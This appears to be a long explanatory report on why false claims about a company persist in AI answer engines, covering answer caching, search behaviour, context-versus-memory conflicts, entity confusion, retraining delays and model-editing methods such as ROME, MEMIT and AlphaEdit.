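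This could easily happen to company X. Suppose a supplier sued it in 2023 but none did in 2025, and the service has stored a correct "Yes" to the question "Did a supplier sue company X in 2023?" A customer then asks "Did a supplier sue company X in 2025?" This differs from the stored question by only one digit, so the service may score it as a closer match than "Was there a court case in 2023 between company X and a supplier?", which asks nearly the same thing as the stored question. The service returns the stored "Yes", which is false for 2025, even though every web page is right and the model has made no mistake.

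*TweakLLM* (2025) measured the trade-off on pairs of questions from the website Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the reused answers didn't properly address the new question. One stricter setup with a threshold of 0.97 cut the errors to about 3% but recognised only around a fifth of the questions that could have shared an answer. These figures are for general questions. The error rate could well be higher for questions about lawsuits, where a year or a company's location can change the answer.

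Similarity matching also makes a correction harder to check. If the provider deletes the stored answer to one question, the same false claim may remain in an answer stored under a different wording of the question. A customer whose question is closer to that wording will still see the claim.

### When a saved answer expires

Most answer caches delete an entry after a set time. Until June 2026, Cloudflare's AI Search kept answers for a fixed 30 days. Cloudflare's *Control AI Search similarity cache freshness* (2026) announced a new default of 48 hours, and developers can now choose anything from 10 minutes to 6 days. API7, whose software manages traffic to AI models, has a default of one day. These are settings in products that other companies build on, and we can't infer from them what ChatGPT or AI Overviews do.

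A cache can also delete an answer when its source changes. Cloudflare links each stored answer to the passages behind it, and clears the cache if those passages change or disappear. This should work well once the index has picked up a blogger's correction to a post, but it can't help before then. It also wouldn't remove an answer about a lawsuit that the model invented, because no passage would change.

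*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) measured how often reused answers were stale, meaning that the source page had changed in any way since the service stored the answer. This test is cautious because it counts a new advertisement as well as a corrected sentence. A provider using it would discard many good answers, which may be why simple time limits are attractive.

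*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the problem with a computer's processor, where the hardware automatically marks a stored value as invalid when the original changes. An answer cache has no such link to the whole web, so the developer has to decide which changes matter and then detect them.

Clearing the cache by hand is faster. Cloudflare's customers can stop the reuse of all their stored answers with one command, but the command doesn't delete the indexed text. If the false post is still in the index, the next answer can repeat the claim and be stored again.

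Google doesn't seem to have disclosed whether it stores finished AI Overviews, or for how long. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, concluded that Google doesn't cache overviews for popular searches. It found that their wording kept changing while their meaning stayed much the same. The changes in wording are evidence against long storage, but Google could still be storing overviews for less time than the gap between checks.

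The Ahrefs result also means an overview that looks freshly written may still contain the false lawsuit claim about company X, because the model can keep rephrasing it from the same sources.

### How the delays add up

Suppose an engine's crawler visits the blogger's post every 7 days. The engine makes its page copies from the index and keeps each one for 1 day, and it keeps finished answers for 12 hours. These figures are invented but plausible given the evidence above.

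In the worst case, the blogger corrects the post just after the crawler has left, so the index keeps the old text for 7 days. Just before the index updates, the engine makes a new page copy from it, which lasts another day. Just before that copy expires, a customer asks about company X, and the engine stores the false answer for another 12 hours. The total is

7 + 1 + 0.5 = 8.5 days

The average is lower because the blogger's edit, the copy and the answer won't usually line up so badly. If their timings are independent and each store refills as soon as an entry expires, the average wait at each stage is half its maximum:

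3.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 4.25 days

On these assumptions, the claim would still appear more than 7 days after the edit in about 11% of cases. So if company X still sees the claim a week later, the correction hasn't necessarily failed.

The refilling assumption fits popular topics. If customers rarely ask about company X, the engine may have no saved page or saved answer when the index updates, in which case the last two delays disappear.

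The longest delay matters most. Storing answers for 10 minutes instead of 12 hours would shorten the average delay by only about 6 hours. But if the engine kept answers for 30 days, as Cloudflare's product once did, the old claim could last up to 38 days, with an average of 19.

The delays don't always add together, because an engine might fetch pages from the live website instead of the index. The page copy and stored answer would then take at most 1.5 days to clear, and 0.75 days on average. But if the model also reads an old snippet from the index, the claim could still last more than a week.

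A provider can avoid most of this waiting by clearing the stores in the right order. It should first update the post in the index or exclude it from retrieval, then delete the page copies, and then delete the stored answers. The delay from these stores then depends on how fast its staff and systems work, rather than on the crawler's schedule or the storage times. If the provider instead deletes the stored answers on day 1, while the index still has the old post, the next customer who asks will get the false claim again, and the provider will seem to have ignored the complaint.

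## Why can the claim survive when the sources are right, and does retraining remove it?

The engine can still mention the lawsuit after the blogger has deleted the false sentence about company X and the provider has updated its index and cleared its page copies and cached answers. The model that writes the answer may hold the claim in its weights and can repeat it whether or not it searches first. The model can also read accurate pages about two companies and attribute one company's lawsuit to the other. In that case, there is no wrong page to correct.

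### When the engine doesn't search

A corrected page can't affect an answer if the engine never looks for it. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about US home internet to several engines every day for up to 90 days. No links appeared in 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 15.6% of Gemini's. On a smaller set of questions about business software from little-known vendors, about 65% of ChatGPT's answers had none.

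An answer without links is a fairly good sign that the engine didn't search, though it doesn't prove it. Chen and Koudas later repeated the home internet questions in a way that showed whether ChatGPT searched. When it didn't, 83.1% of the earlier answers to the same question had no links, compared with 7.1% when it did. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, through OpenAI's developer interface, so the ChatGPT app may search more or less often.

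A model may not search the web even when it has access. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) enabled web access for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the model returned no links for most informational and shopping questions unless the prompt explicitly asked for a search.

Answers that a model draws from its weights can be out of date even on prominent subjects. In 2025 DW, Germany's international broadcaster, described a study in which an AI assistant identified Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office. News sites around the world had the right name by then, so a shortage of accurate pages could not have caused the error, though an old copy of a page could have.

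### Fifteen assistants and 50 questions

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a broader test of outdated answers. In early July 2026, its author asked 15 assistants 50 questions, in German and in English, using the default consumer settings. The answers to 44 questions had recently changed, including prices, laws and the holders of public offices. The other six were controls whose answers had not changed.

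| Errors per 100 answers | Assistants |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Claude |
| 3 | DeepSeek, Meta AI |
| 7 | Grok, Kimi, Manus |
| 8 | ChatGPT |
| 10 | Qwen |
| 16 | Gemini |
| 20 | Google AI Mode |
| 21 | Perplexity, Sakana |
| 30 | Mistral |
| 37 | ERNIE |
| 52 | Copilot |

Of the 1,500 scored answers, 242 were outdated or wrong, which the article rounds to one in six. But the 1,500 must include the controls, because it equals 15 assistants answering all 50 questions in two languages. All the errors concerned facts that had changed, so the error rate on those facts was 242 out of 1,320, or about 18%.

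None of the 195 control answers, which apparently include some from a partial rerun, reported a change that hadn't happened. One control was a deliberate trap, because a German commission had recommended raising the monthly broadcasting fee from €18.36 to €18.94 but the increase never became law. All 15 assistants gave €18.36.

The author explains the spread by saying that assistants that visibly searched for every question stayed current, while those that relied on stored knowledge did not. This fits how Claude and Meta AI changed. They almost never mentioned Lindsey Vonn's crash in Seer Interactive's test the previous winter, probably because they weren't searching, but they came out near the top in July.

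A failure to search doesn't explain Copilot's errors, because it visibly searched and still got about half the answers wrong. Google AI Mode made 20 errors despite having access to Google's index. These engines may have retrieved old pages, or they may have retrieved new ones and still given the model's stored answer. The test can't distinguish between the two.

Answers also varied by language. Germany's reduced VAT rate for restaurant meals came back into force on 1 January 2026, but ChatGPT gave the right rate only in German and the old one in English. Company X should therefore check for the false claim in every language its customers use. An answer with a recent date can also contain old information. Mistral, for example, gave the 2024 price of Germany's national public transport ticket as the price "in 2026".

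The author scored what each assistant displayed and calls the counts "directional, not lab-grade". With so few runs, the difference between Manus and ChatGPT is not meaningful, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Claude and Copilot.

The article also concludes that the assistants give outdated information about companies rather than inventing it. The controls are weak evidence for this because they covered six well-documented public facts, such as the US minimum wage, while company X's lawsuit never happened and few people have written about it. Perplexity also gave a German tax allowance that matched neither the current figure nor the previous year's. The article's advice to allow 6 to 18 months for a correction campaign is also a judgement, since the test didn't follow any fact over time.

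### Guessing when the weights hold no answer

If the engine doesn't search and the model has learned nothing about company X, it can either say so or make something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that penalises wrong guesses. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right:

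hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined answers)

For example, a model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only a fifth of its responses were wrong.

Artificial Analysis reported that the rate differed widely between leading models in autumn 2026. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model do the most work before answering. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

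OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose a little with the November model. So a newer model may be more likely than the one before it to invent a settlement that company X never paid.

Company X can't use these figures to predict how often an engine will make false claims about it, because the questions cover general knowledge rather than small firms, and a good search can supply an answer that the weights lack. But if an engine doesn't search, a model that guesses on half of the questions it can't answer is a much greater risk than one that guesses on 4%.

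### When the weights override the page

When the engine does search, the model may receive a page that contradicts what it learned in training. Researchers usually study this conflict by showing a model a false statement about something it learned correctly. In Company X's case, the page is true and the learned claim is false. The model presumably handles both conflicts in a similar way, but here it should follow the page.

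Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works such as films. Before each question, the model read one sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. On this evidence, a model that reads a single clear denial will usually follow it.

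In another version of the test, the conversation included the model's own answer before the user presented a source that disagreed, and the models were less likely to follow the source. The table shows how often each model switched. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to decide which subjects were well known.

| Model | Switched on little-known subjects | Switched on well-known subjects |
|---|---:|---:|
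| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

The situation is similar when a customer reads about the false lawsuit in an answer and then pastes in company X's denial. Asking again in a new conversation may work better than arguing in the old one.

False stored claims might be easier to override than true ones. In a related test, Llama followed the contradicting sentence 83% of the time when its original answer was wrong and 57% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference. Llama's wrong answers probably came from facts it had learned weakly, so a falsehood that many websites have repeated may not be any easier to override.

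The instructions given to the model had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five followed it every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Providers give their models standing instructions that users don't normally see, so a customer can't tell how much weight an engine gives what it retrieves.

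Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, as a partial defence against planted documents. But the same instruction could lead a model to reject an accurate denial from company X. The experiments used artificial sentences rather than real search results, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to working answer engines.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran similar tests on 31 openly available models. They typically told the model that Poland's capital was London and then asked for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the stored answer about 24% of the time, and larger models generally did so more often. The share was only 7% for company founders and headquarters, but many of the smaller models had never learned those facts, so they had no stored answer to give.

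In one model, Qwen3-14B, how the researchers phrased the question changed the share of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. Two customers who ask about the same lawsuit in different words could therefore get opposite answers, even if the model is given the same corrected page both times.

When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, every model became more likely to follow the text, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. A denial that describes the alleged lawsuit and explains how company X knows it doesn't exist may therefore work better than one line saying that the story is false.

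A claim about a lawsuit that a court has since dismissed may be particularly hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, reports that retrieved text was least effective at changing a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether the fact was of this kind mattered more than how popular the subject was. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to an entry in Wikidata, a public database, as a sign of changing facts. But those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film, so the keynote paper's finding seems more relevant to a lawsuit.

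### Well-known and little-known companies

A model's weights usually hold more about a famous company than about a small one. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how this affects an older model, GPT-4o. They had it rank products and services using text from a web search, then swapped two of the names throughout the text and asked for a new ranking. The entries moved by an average of 2.60 places for popular subjects such as SUVs and 4.63 places for niche subjects such as family lawyers in Toronto, which suggests that the retrieved text had more influence on the niche rankings.

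On the popular subjects, an average of 16% of the names in GPT-4o's rankings appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. Among car brands, the figure ranged from 3% for Honda to 73% for Infiniti.

Chen and Koudas found the same mixture of sources in ChatGPT. Its search had retrieved every page it cited, but 46% of its mentions of brands the user hadn't named were not supported by any cited page. So an answer can link to real, accurate pages while its claim about company X comes from the model's weights.

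When ChatGPT cited a page on someone else's website that named one of the little-known software vendors, the odds of ChatGPT naming that vendor were about 40 times higher. For the large internet providers, they were about 4 times higher. A small firm may therefore find it easier to correct an answer by getting accurate pages published, but a single false page can also do it more damage. A famous company is better protected against one bad page but may have more trouble with a claim that is already in the model's weights. Both studies looked at product recommendations, and the results might differ for accusations.

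### When the model merges two companies

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two reasons why models misidentify people and organisations. The first is that a name can be ambiguous, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle Obama. The second is that the same person or organisation can go by several names, like the rugby team called both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

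The mix-up between the Leeds and Ohio firms called company X could begin with a missing location. Suppose the Ohio page says "Company X is defending a lawsuit over a broken ladder" but names the state only in its heading, which the engine has cut off. The model then has little information to distinguish the two firms.

Researchers who extract facts from language models face the same problem. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool that builds a database by questioning a model. The tool supplies a description with each name so that the model can tell namesakes apart. When a new name comes up, the tool shows the model the most similar existing entries with their descriptions, and the model can match the name to one of them, declare it new or abstain. A cautious setting allows a match only above a chosen similarity, such as 90%, which results in fewer wrong merges but more duplicate entries.

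A merge can be wrong even when the names differ. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) includes examples that human reviewers checked. One entry correctly combined "MBTA" with "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority", but another wrongly combined GSettings and dconf, two separate pieces of Linux software that work together.

Since descriptions help distinguish namesakes, company X could put its location, trade and registration number near its name on its own pages. But it doesn't control the passages about the Ohio firm, and a customer who asks only "Has company X been sued?" gives the model little information to tell the two firms apart.

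Accurate sources don't guarantee an accurate summary, even when there is only one subject. In Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews, 11.0% of claims lacked support in the cited pages, and about 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. One overview described NASA's Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

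Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully an overview reflected them. So if a respected newspaper published the truth about company X, that might help Google find it, but the overview could still misstate it. In business and finance, the sources supported 91.4% of claims. The researchers didn't separately count cases where an overview mixed up two companies or people, so we don't know how many of the errors were of this kind.

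### How long until a model with newer knowledge?

Retraining might remove a false claim from the weights, but a correction can only enter the new model's main training data if someone publishes it before the knowledge cutoff. Providers release models months after that date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as April 2026, and the firm's page for another setting of the model, *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*, gives the release as September 2026, a gap of about five months. The gap was ten months for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a cutoff of January 2025 and came out in November 2025. These two examples don't show how long the gap is for newer Gemini models or for Claude.

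The full wait is longer, because company X also has to wait for the next cutoff. If a provider's cutoffs are D months apart and each model comes out G months after its cutoff, a correction published at a random time takes

average wait = D/2 + G

longest wait = D + G

to reach a released model. Suppose the cutoffs are six months apart, which is an invented figure. With GPT-6 Astra's five-month gap, the wait would be 8 months on average and 11 at most. With Gemini 3 Pro's ten-month gap, it would be 13 months on average and 16 at most.

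New version numbers appear much more often than this. In November 2026, OpenAI replaced the two-month-old GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis covered the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, when its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, was only weeks old. A provider can make a new version by training an existing model further, without collecting a new set of web pages. Company X therefore needs to compare the date of its correction with the model's cutoff, not its release date.

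Old models can also remain in use after a replacement comes out. A business that built an answer engine on GPT-6 Astra may not switch to the newer model straight away, so its customers could keep seeing a claim that no longer appears in ChatGPT's answers.

### Why a new model may repeat the claim

Even a model with a later cutoff can have the false claim in its weights, because providers typically train on web pages collected over many years. If a crawler copied the blogger's post in 2024 and the blogger deleted it in 2025, a model trained in 2026 can still learn the claim from the 2024 copy or from any websites that copied the post. To keep the claim out, the provider would have to find and remove those copies from the training data, which company X can't do itself.

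One correction may also have little effect when many pages repeat the claim. Suppose 40 pages reported the supplier's lawsuit in 2023, and one newspaper published a note when the court dismissed it in 2025. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the text of all 41 pages, and ordinary training has no step that checks whether the newest page supersedes the rest. The model might learn from the note that the case is over, but it was trained on far more text that describes the case as active.

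Fouilhé and colleagues cite evidence that models recall facts better when the facts appear more often in the training data. In their own tests, 17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to keep to a stored answer about a country that people mention often. The pattern disappeared in the largest model, Qwen3-32B, possibly because models trained on vast amounts of text store even rare facts firmly. If so, a claim that appeared on only a few pages could also become hard to correct.

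Retraining doesn't prevent entity confusion either. The new model learns from accurate pages about the Leeds and Ohio firms and may link them again, or for the first time. It may also guess. An invented settlement might disappear because the new model happens to guess differently, but rewording the question could bring it back or produce a new invention. The American activist Robby Starbuck has complained of false claims from successive Google models.

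A new model may therefore stop making the claim, but retraining does not guarantee this. Company X would have to check again after each release, including for claims that an earlier model had stopped making.

### What later training can add

After the main training, providers train a model further on smaller, selected sets of examples. At this stage, they could use many differently worded questions and answers to teach the model that company X has never been in court, without waiting for the next knowledge cutoff. But this may not remove the old association, and the provider would have to check that the model hadn't also started denying real lawsuits against other companies. A provider could also try to change the one fact directly in the model's weights.

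Later training can also change how the model handles questions about anyone, which would help people who haven't complained yet. A provider could train it to search before answering questions about a company's legal record, to follow reliable pages that contradict what it learned in training, and to say it found no evidence when the search returns nothing.

The effect of this later training stage depends on how the provider does it. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the stage. It raised the share of stored answers by an average of 20.9 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral, from the French company Mistral, but lowered it by 12.7 points in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Training a model to resist false documents could therefore make it less responsive to corrections, unless the provider tests for both.

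For company X, training the model to search is probably the most useful of these changes, because a corrected page could then affect answers within days or weeks, without a new model. It would help less with the confusion between Leeds and Ohio, where the engine has already searched and found the right pages.

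## Can one fact be changed inside the model?

Researchers can change a model's answer about a single fact in seconds by altering a small part of its weights, while a newly trained model may be months away. In tests, the new answer often doesn't last in ordinary use. The methods also work poorly for denials, the kind of correction company X is most likely to need.

The best-known methods use an approach called locate-then-edit. ROME (2022) changes one fact at a time. MEMIT (2023) extended it to change many facts at once, across several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) is designed to keep each change from affecting everything else the model has learned.

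### Finding where the model keeps a fact

A model breaks text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. ROME's developers looked for the hidden states that a given answer depends on. They scrambled the subject's name in a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original hidden states one at a time, for each token at each layer. If restoring a hidden state brought back the right answer, that token and layer carried the fact.

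*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls these the decisive token and the decisive layer. The decisive token is often the last one in the subject's name. Researchers usually edit layers 4 to 8 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion weights.

Each of these layers contains a weight matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Editors treat it as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list that enters W at the decisive token, and it roughly represents "company X". The value v = Wk is the list that comes out, which later layers use to produce facts about company X.

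To edit a fact, the researcher first records the subject's key, k\*. A search then adjusts the value in small steps until the model gives the wanted answer, which yields a new value, v\*. The last step is to change W so that k\* produces v\*. The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the gap between the new value and the current one. The rest of the formula applies the whole gap to k\* and a share of it, k\*ᵀk / k\*ᵀk\*, to any other key k. The share depends on how much the two keys overlap.

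### A worked example

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is k\* = (1, 1), and the edit should change W so that it maps this key to v\* = (0, 2).

At present Wk\* = (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1). Since k\*ᵀk\* = 2, the change and the edited matrix are

ΔW = [−0.5 −0.5; 0.5 0.5]

W + ΔW = [0.5 −0.5; 0.5 1.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The edited matrix turns (1, 1) into (0, 2), so the edit succeeds. But it also turns the key (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), although nobody asked for that. This key overlaps with k\* by half, so it receives half the gap. The key (1, −1) is at a right angle to k\*, has no overlap with it, and still produces (1, −1).

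Similar subjects probably have overlapping keys. Suppose a model says that a teacher called John Smith was convicted of fraud, when the convicted man is a builder with the same name. An edit that clears the teacher may also clear the builder. Adding a description after the name, as in "Was John Smith, the teacher, convicted of fraud?", might not help, because these models read from left to right and the key reflects only the name and the words before it. The same goes for the Leeds and Ohio firms called company X.

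ROME's full version reduces the damage by taking account of the keys that ordinary text uses. It collects them from a large sample of Wikipedia and summarises them in a matrix C, and the change becomes

ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

This steers the change towards directions that other text seldom uses. MEMIT uses similar statistics but doesn't require every edit to succeed exactly. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as minimising the errors on the edited facts plus a penalty for disturbing other keys, with the developer choosing the size of the penalty. AlphaEdit allows changes only in directions that the protected keys don't use at all.

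The table shows three of these rules applied to the example. The assumed C for ROME has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily. The assumed protected key for AlphaEdit is (1, 0).

| Key | Simplified formula | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0), a similar subject | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0) |
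| (1, −1), unrelated to the edit | (1, −1) | (1.6, −1.6) | (2, −2) |

ROME disturbs the similar subject less, and AlphaEdit doesn't disturb it at all. But both change the third key, which the simplified formula left alone. This example has only two directions, so reducing the effect on the similar subject means changing the third key. A real layer has thousands of directions, which makes it easier to avoid disturbing other facts, but the model stores far more facts than that. Liu and colleagues point out that AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate in practice.

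### Four ways to score an edit

Researchers usually score an edit on four measures. Suppose a provider wants the model to say that a court dismissed the supplier's lawsuit against company X.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | New answers to the question used for the edit | "How did the supplier's case against company X end?" |
| Generality | New answers to rewordings of that question | "What happened after a supplier took company X to court?" |
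| Locality | Unchanged answers to unrelated questions | "How did the ladder case against the Ohio firm end?" |
| Portability | Right answers that need reasoning from the new fact | "Does company X have a supplier lawsuit pending?" |

Each score is the share of test questions on which the edited model responds as intended. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that many studies have left out portability. Portability may be the most important of the four scores for company X, because a bank's credit officer is more likely to ask whether the firm has legal problems than how one case ended.

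### Why the success rate fell from 96% to 38.5%

Earlier studies reported that about 96% of edits succeeded. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing under more realistic conditions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They took 12,715 quiz-style questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-weight model, had answered wrongly. For each question, they edited the right answer into a fresh copy of the model and then asked the question normally. Across six methods, the edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly. The figure was 55.2% for MEMIT, 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for FT-M, a form of ordinary further training. AlphaEdit wasn't among the six.

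Much of the difference came from how the earlier studies scored answers. Many used teacher forcing, where the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer at each step, which a customer asking about company X can't do. For example, a model asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married should answer "Horacio Coppola". If it gets the first name wrong, the test still gives it "Horacio" before it predicts the next word, so the first mistake doesn't lead to another.

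The earlier tests also cut off each answer once it reached the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues asked one edited model when April Fools' Day ends at noon, the output was "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that cuts this off after "April 1st" marks it as correct. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% with the cutoff and 47.8% when the model could finish its answer. Company X could have the same problem if an edited model's answer begins with a statement that nobody has sued the firm but then describes the lawsuit.

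A provider that used editing to handle complaints would also have to make many edits to the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate across the methods and three models was about 9%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. FT-M did best, at 23% to 53% depending on the model, but it badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, later batches quickly undid the first.

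A provider might reach 1,000 edits quickly. If only 2% of the 76,626 correction requests OpenAI received were about what ChatGPT says rather than account details, that would be more than 1,500 requests.

MEMIT did better when Yang and colleagues made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, although no method passed 30% on that many edits. A provider might therefore prefer to collect complaints and make the corrections together. With weekly batches, a complaint would wait an extra 3.5 days on average before the provider changed the model.

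### When the correction is a denial

Editing methods are designed to replace one answer, such as a date of birth, with another. The dismissed lawsuit fits this pattern fairly well, because "dismissed" can replace "pending". An invented accusation doesn't fit, because there is no true answer to substitute. If the model says that John Smith was convicted of fraud, the correction is that he was never convicted, not that he was convicted of a different crime.

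The obvious approach is to edit the denial into the model. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this in their 2025 paper, using nine locate-then-edit methods, four datasets and two models. In one example, the model correctly gave French as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. In the usual test, the researchers edited in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and checked that the model then said "English". They also edited in the statement that her mother language is *not* English, and again asked the model what her mother language is.

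The edited models often answered "English" anyway. The table gives the range across the nine methods for Llama-3-8B. Only the first column of percentages should be high.

| Dataset | Edit "is English", ask "is" | Edit "is English", ask "is not" | Edit "is not English", ask "is" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-Counterfact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
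| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

The last column matters most for defamation. The model answered correctly, with French, before the edit, but it learned the claim that the edit denied. Using one of these methods to add "John Smith was not convicted of fraud" might therefore strengthen the link between John Smith and fraud.

On Wiki-Counterfact, the models gave the edited answer to negated questions only 4% to 8% of the time, so Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. But even on that dataset, denials edited into the models backfired in at least a third of cases. Results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B were similar but varied more, partly because some methods could barely make the ordinary edits. Each model had received 2,000 edits, so a single denial might do less harm.

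This probably happens because the formula ties the subject's key to a value that makes "English" more likely, and the words between the name and the answer have little influence on the key or the value. Liu and colleagues compare this with adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, whatever the text means.

A provider could avoid naming the crime by editing in the answer "No" to "Was John Smith convicted of fraud?" The model might then link John Smith with "No" in general and say no when asked whether he is a qualified teacher. None of these studies tested that exact edit, but another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that yes-or-no questions are difficult. They edited in a new fact and asked the model whether a sentence stating it was true or false. On Multi-Counterfact, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time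 but judged the matching sentence correctly only 37.3% of the time. A customer who asks "Is it true that John Smith was convicted?" could therefore get a different answer from one who asks what he was convicted of.

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write negated versions of 1,000 facts into models, then tested whether the models could spot false statements in negated text. Performance improved slightly, but the editing didn't solve the problem.

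### Does the old claim leave the weights?

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a shared mechanism. The edit makes the model pay excessive attention to the altered subject, which overrides the stored fact rather than replacing it. Blocking this mechanism with a single mask, or filter, on the model made new ROME edits succeed less often. One mask shouldn't have affected them all if each edit had only rewritten its own fact.

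*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) traced the knowledge that survives an edit to particular components in the model's later layers. Certain prompts can still bring back the original answer. For company X, the false claim would reappear whenever a customer worded a question in a way that got past the edit.

Editing a model again may not fully fix a bad edit. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that repeated changes leave traces that build up, make the model less stable and permanently reduce how far its memory can be restored. A provider that got an edit wrong would do better to go back to a saved copy of the original model than to edit it again. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even single edits consistently made models less certain of their answers when the researchers varied the wording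 of the questions, and that the usual tests missed this.

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. It needs no replacement fact, so it could suit a denial better. A simple version trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, and also trains it on other text to protect the rest of what it has learned. If the model learned about the false lawsuit from the blogger's post, unlearning would target that post and its copies.

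But unlearning can leave the old knowledge in place too. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* found the same patterns in what it calls superficial unlearning. And if the model invented the lawsuit, there is no post to unlearn. Unlike an edit, which is meant to supply the right answer, even fully successful unlearning would leave the model with no information on whether anyone has sued company X. A model that tends to guess might then invent another lawsuit.

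### Training the model to use the edit

Newer methods try to fix some of these weaknesses with additional training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EtCon* that an edited model may hold the new fact and still fail to use it when writing freely. Their method first edits the fact into a few layers, limiting how far each edit can move the model. In a second stage, called consolidation, the model writes several full answers to each question. These answers are scored, and the model is trained to make the better ones more likely.

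The second stage, consolidation, greatly improved even older methods. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from the ZsRE dataset, it raised AlphaEdit's reliability from 18.7% to 50.4% and FT-M's from 16.6% to 62.9%. The complete EtCon method reached 73.5%. But consolidation couldn't repair a model that the edits had already ruined. On another dataset, Qwen2.5-7B scored zero after AlphaEdit and still scored zero after consolidation.

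The scoring has to be strict because a model can give the edited answer and then retract it. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, one model's reasoning identified the football coach Fernando Santos as Portuguese. The model then gave the edited answer, "United States of America", but added that he was Portuguese after all. An answer about company X that denied the lawsuit and then took back the denial would hardly count as a correction.

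Consolidation might handle denials better than ROME's formula, because a provider could reward any answer that correctly says there was no lawsuit. But EtCon's tests used replacement facts, so we don't know whether it works for denials.

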